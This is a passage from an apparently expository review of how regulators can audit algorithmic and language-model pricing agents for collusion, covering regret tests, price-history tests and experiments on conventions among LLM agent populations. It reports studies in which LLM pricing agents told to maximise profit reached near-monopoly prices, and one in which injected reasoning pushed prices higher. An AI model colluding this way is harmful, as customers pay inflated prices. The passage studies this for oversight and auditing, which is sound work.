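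The test has a more serious weakness when a wide range of costs is plausible. The 2025 paper simulates two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, in 100 runs of a million rounds. They mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium's prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the auditor assumed a cost of 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost but pass if the auditor allowed costs as high as 0.3. These figures leave out the margin for sampling error. After only a million rounds, the paper's formula makes that margin larger than any possible regret, so every seller would fail the full test.

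As in the stag hunt, low regret in a market doesn't show which equilibrium the firms have reached. In Asker and colleagues' market, for example, both competitive prices give zero regret. The audit can show that firms are playing some equilibrium of the single-round game (or a mixture that a shared signal could coordinate), but the auditor has to look at their actions to see which one.

### Auditing firms from prices alone

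Carissimo and colleagues propose a test that needs only two firms' price histories. It asks whether each owner could have chosen its program's settings to maximise its own profit. The benchmark is the one equilibrium in settings that their simulations found, which has an exploration rate of about 28%, a step size of 0.12 and a weight on future profits of 0.22, and produces noisy prices near the bottom of the range. The auditor makes up to three checks:

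1. If prices hardly vary, reject the idea that the owners chose their settings competitively.
2. If prices vary, compare the two firms' price distributions, and reject if they clearly differ.
3. If the distributions are similar, reject if the average price is far above the competitive level.

This test needs much less data than a regret audit, but its benchmark comes from one market, with two Q-learners, seven prices and no costs. Asker and colleagues' counterfactual programs would fail the first check because they settle on a steady price, even though that price is competitive. Two honest firms with different costs could easily fail the second check. Carissimo and colleagues suggest comparing distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which assumes independent observations. A learning program's successive prices depend on one another, so without a correction the test would find differences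 too often. A rejection is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the owners coordinated.

Past prices alone cannot show how a program would respond to events that never occurred. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) describes a price history as one path through a program's policy, and notes that a pricing game with two firms and only three prices each can have 101 equilibria. Two firms that have always charged the high price could be using grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift or no punishment at all. A regulator who can obtain a copy of the program can test its responses more directly with a shock test.

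### Conventions among language-model agents

Language-model agents don't follow an explicit update rule. They can adapt within a conversation, because earlier rounds become part of the text they respond to, and across conversations, by saving notes and reading them later. Their provider can also retrain the model, which may change how every agent built on it behaves. A tester can separate these effects by clearing the conversation while keeping the notes, clearing both, and then changing the model version while keeping everything else the same.

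In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested the first kind of adaptation. In their main experiment, 24 agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With each of four models, including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents settled on a single name. Populations of up to 200 agents also settled on one.

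Groups settled on some names far more often than others. Ashery and colleagues investigated why by testing how Llama 3.1 agents chose between two names, Q and M, after different histories. With no history, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, not a statistically significant preference. They nearly always kept a name after a match and switched after a mismatch, but two mismatches in a row revealed an asymmetry. An agent that had played M and then Q, and whose partner chose the other name each time, returned to M 85% of the time. With the names swapped, it returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, and later matches reinforced this lead. Testing only agents with no history would have missed the bias that determines which equilibrium the group reaches.

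Using this method is close to writing down an update rule, but it works only for small games. Five interactions have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories with two names and 10 billion with ten.

Ashery and colleagues also ran a shock test. After a population had settled on one of two names, they added committed agents, which always used the other name, and looked for the smallest group that could convert everyone else. The size of that group depended on both the model and the name. With Llama 3, one committed agent among 48 was enough to overturn the weaker name, while one case with Llama 2 required 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents, so universal use of it was not stable.

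These experiments ran each model 20 to 40 times to see which of the ten names won. In the 27 runs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a name that wins 5% of the time would have a one in four chance of never winning.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the agents might be reproducing naming experiments from their training data. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues cited the biases that emerged among initially unbiased agents and the effects of committed minorities. Neither finding fully answers the objection. Changing a familiar game's payoffs can show whether agents respond to the payoffs or repeat patterns from their training data.

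*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) made such changes in one part of a 9,115-run study of twelve small open-weight models. In one version of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperating paid more whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of the final rounds, as people often do in the original game, although it had nothing to gain. For the stag hunt, a tester could rename the actions and lower the value of a hare from 3 to 1. Agents that respond to the payoffs should then need only a 1/4 chance of meeting another stag hunter, instead of 3/4, to hunt stag themselves.

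Conventions formed in ten of Bin Tareaf's twelve models. At first, several models seemed to agree without any negotiation. In five of them, all of the first twenty interactions were matches on the first name in the list. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list. The five models still agreed on the same name, but needed 75 to 129 interactions instead of about 50. They evidently shared a preference for that name, and the common order had sped up their agreement. (Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the names from the start.)

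The tipping points also varied between models. Two models switched when committed agents made up 20% of the population, five needed 30% or 40%, and two didn't switch even at 40%. In earlier experiments with people, the threshold was between 21% and 25%. A threshold measured with one language model therefore shouldn't be used for another, or for people.

Irrelevant details of the instructions can matter as much as the payoffs. Reversing the order in which the two actions were listed lowered one model's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 58 percentage points. Only 8 of 71 such changes had a clear effect, but a tester can't know in advance which ones will. Changes to what agents were told, such as giving them a selfish personality or asking them to reason step by step, had an effect in 56 of 111 comparisons.

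When agents communicate, the tester should also record what each agent saw. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies language-model agents in stag hunts with corrupted public information. It distinguishes the agents' original choices from the actions shown to later agents, because false reports alone can make cooperation appear to collapse. The paper also warns that theories of belief learning are useful reference points but don't establish that language models learn that way.

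### Pricing by language-model agents

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language-model agents in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. They instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning cooperation or retaliation. The agents saw both firms' past prices and their own sales, but not the demand formula. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. According to Lee, these GPT-4 agents played for only 300 rounds, a tiny fraction of what Calvano and colleagues' programs needed.

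Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level. Someone who tests only one wording could therefore badly misjudge how the same model will behave under another.

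They also tested how the agents' written reasoning affects their prices. They returned a simulation to an earlier point, replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage from another run, which advised avoiding a price war, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such reasoning affects prices, although it doesn't show that the text fully explains the agent's choice.

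An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results, first obtained with GPT-4, also hold for the more capable GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. But Lee's experiments, published in October 2026, show that these results don't extend to every model.

Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each firm saw the last 20 rounds and could pass itself a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. When all four firms used the same model, the results were:

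| Model used by all four firms | Average collusion index |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | No gain over competition |

The GPT firms' prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. The firms were not competing, and lower prices would have left both them and their customers better off.

Lee also tested all six pairings of models, with two firms using each model, and a market with one firm per model. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than the single-model markets they combined, while markets that included Claude were less collusive. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT firms were enough to stop any market from settling.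 The effect of unfamiliar partners therefore depends on which models they are, so testing with one outside model is not enough.

The firms that raised prices earned less than some of their rivals. In mixed markets, DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. The others charged a few cents less than Gemini, which cut its price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, so fear of its retaliation is unlikely to have kept prices high. A regulator who looked only for the firm that led prices up would miss the firms that gained most.

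These results are recent, but they come from the cheapest models with little reasoning, and Bin Tareaf's come from models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so neither study shows how the most capable models of late 2026 would behave.

Retraining can also reverse a result. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds, while Qwen2.5-7B, a later model of the same size from the same developer, cooperated in all of them. An owner should therefore record the exact model version and instructions used in a test, and repeat the test whenever either changes. The owner should also repeat it after learning that a competitor has switched models, since two of four firms were enough to unsettle Lee's markets.
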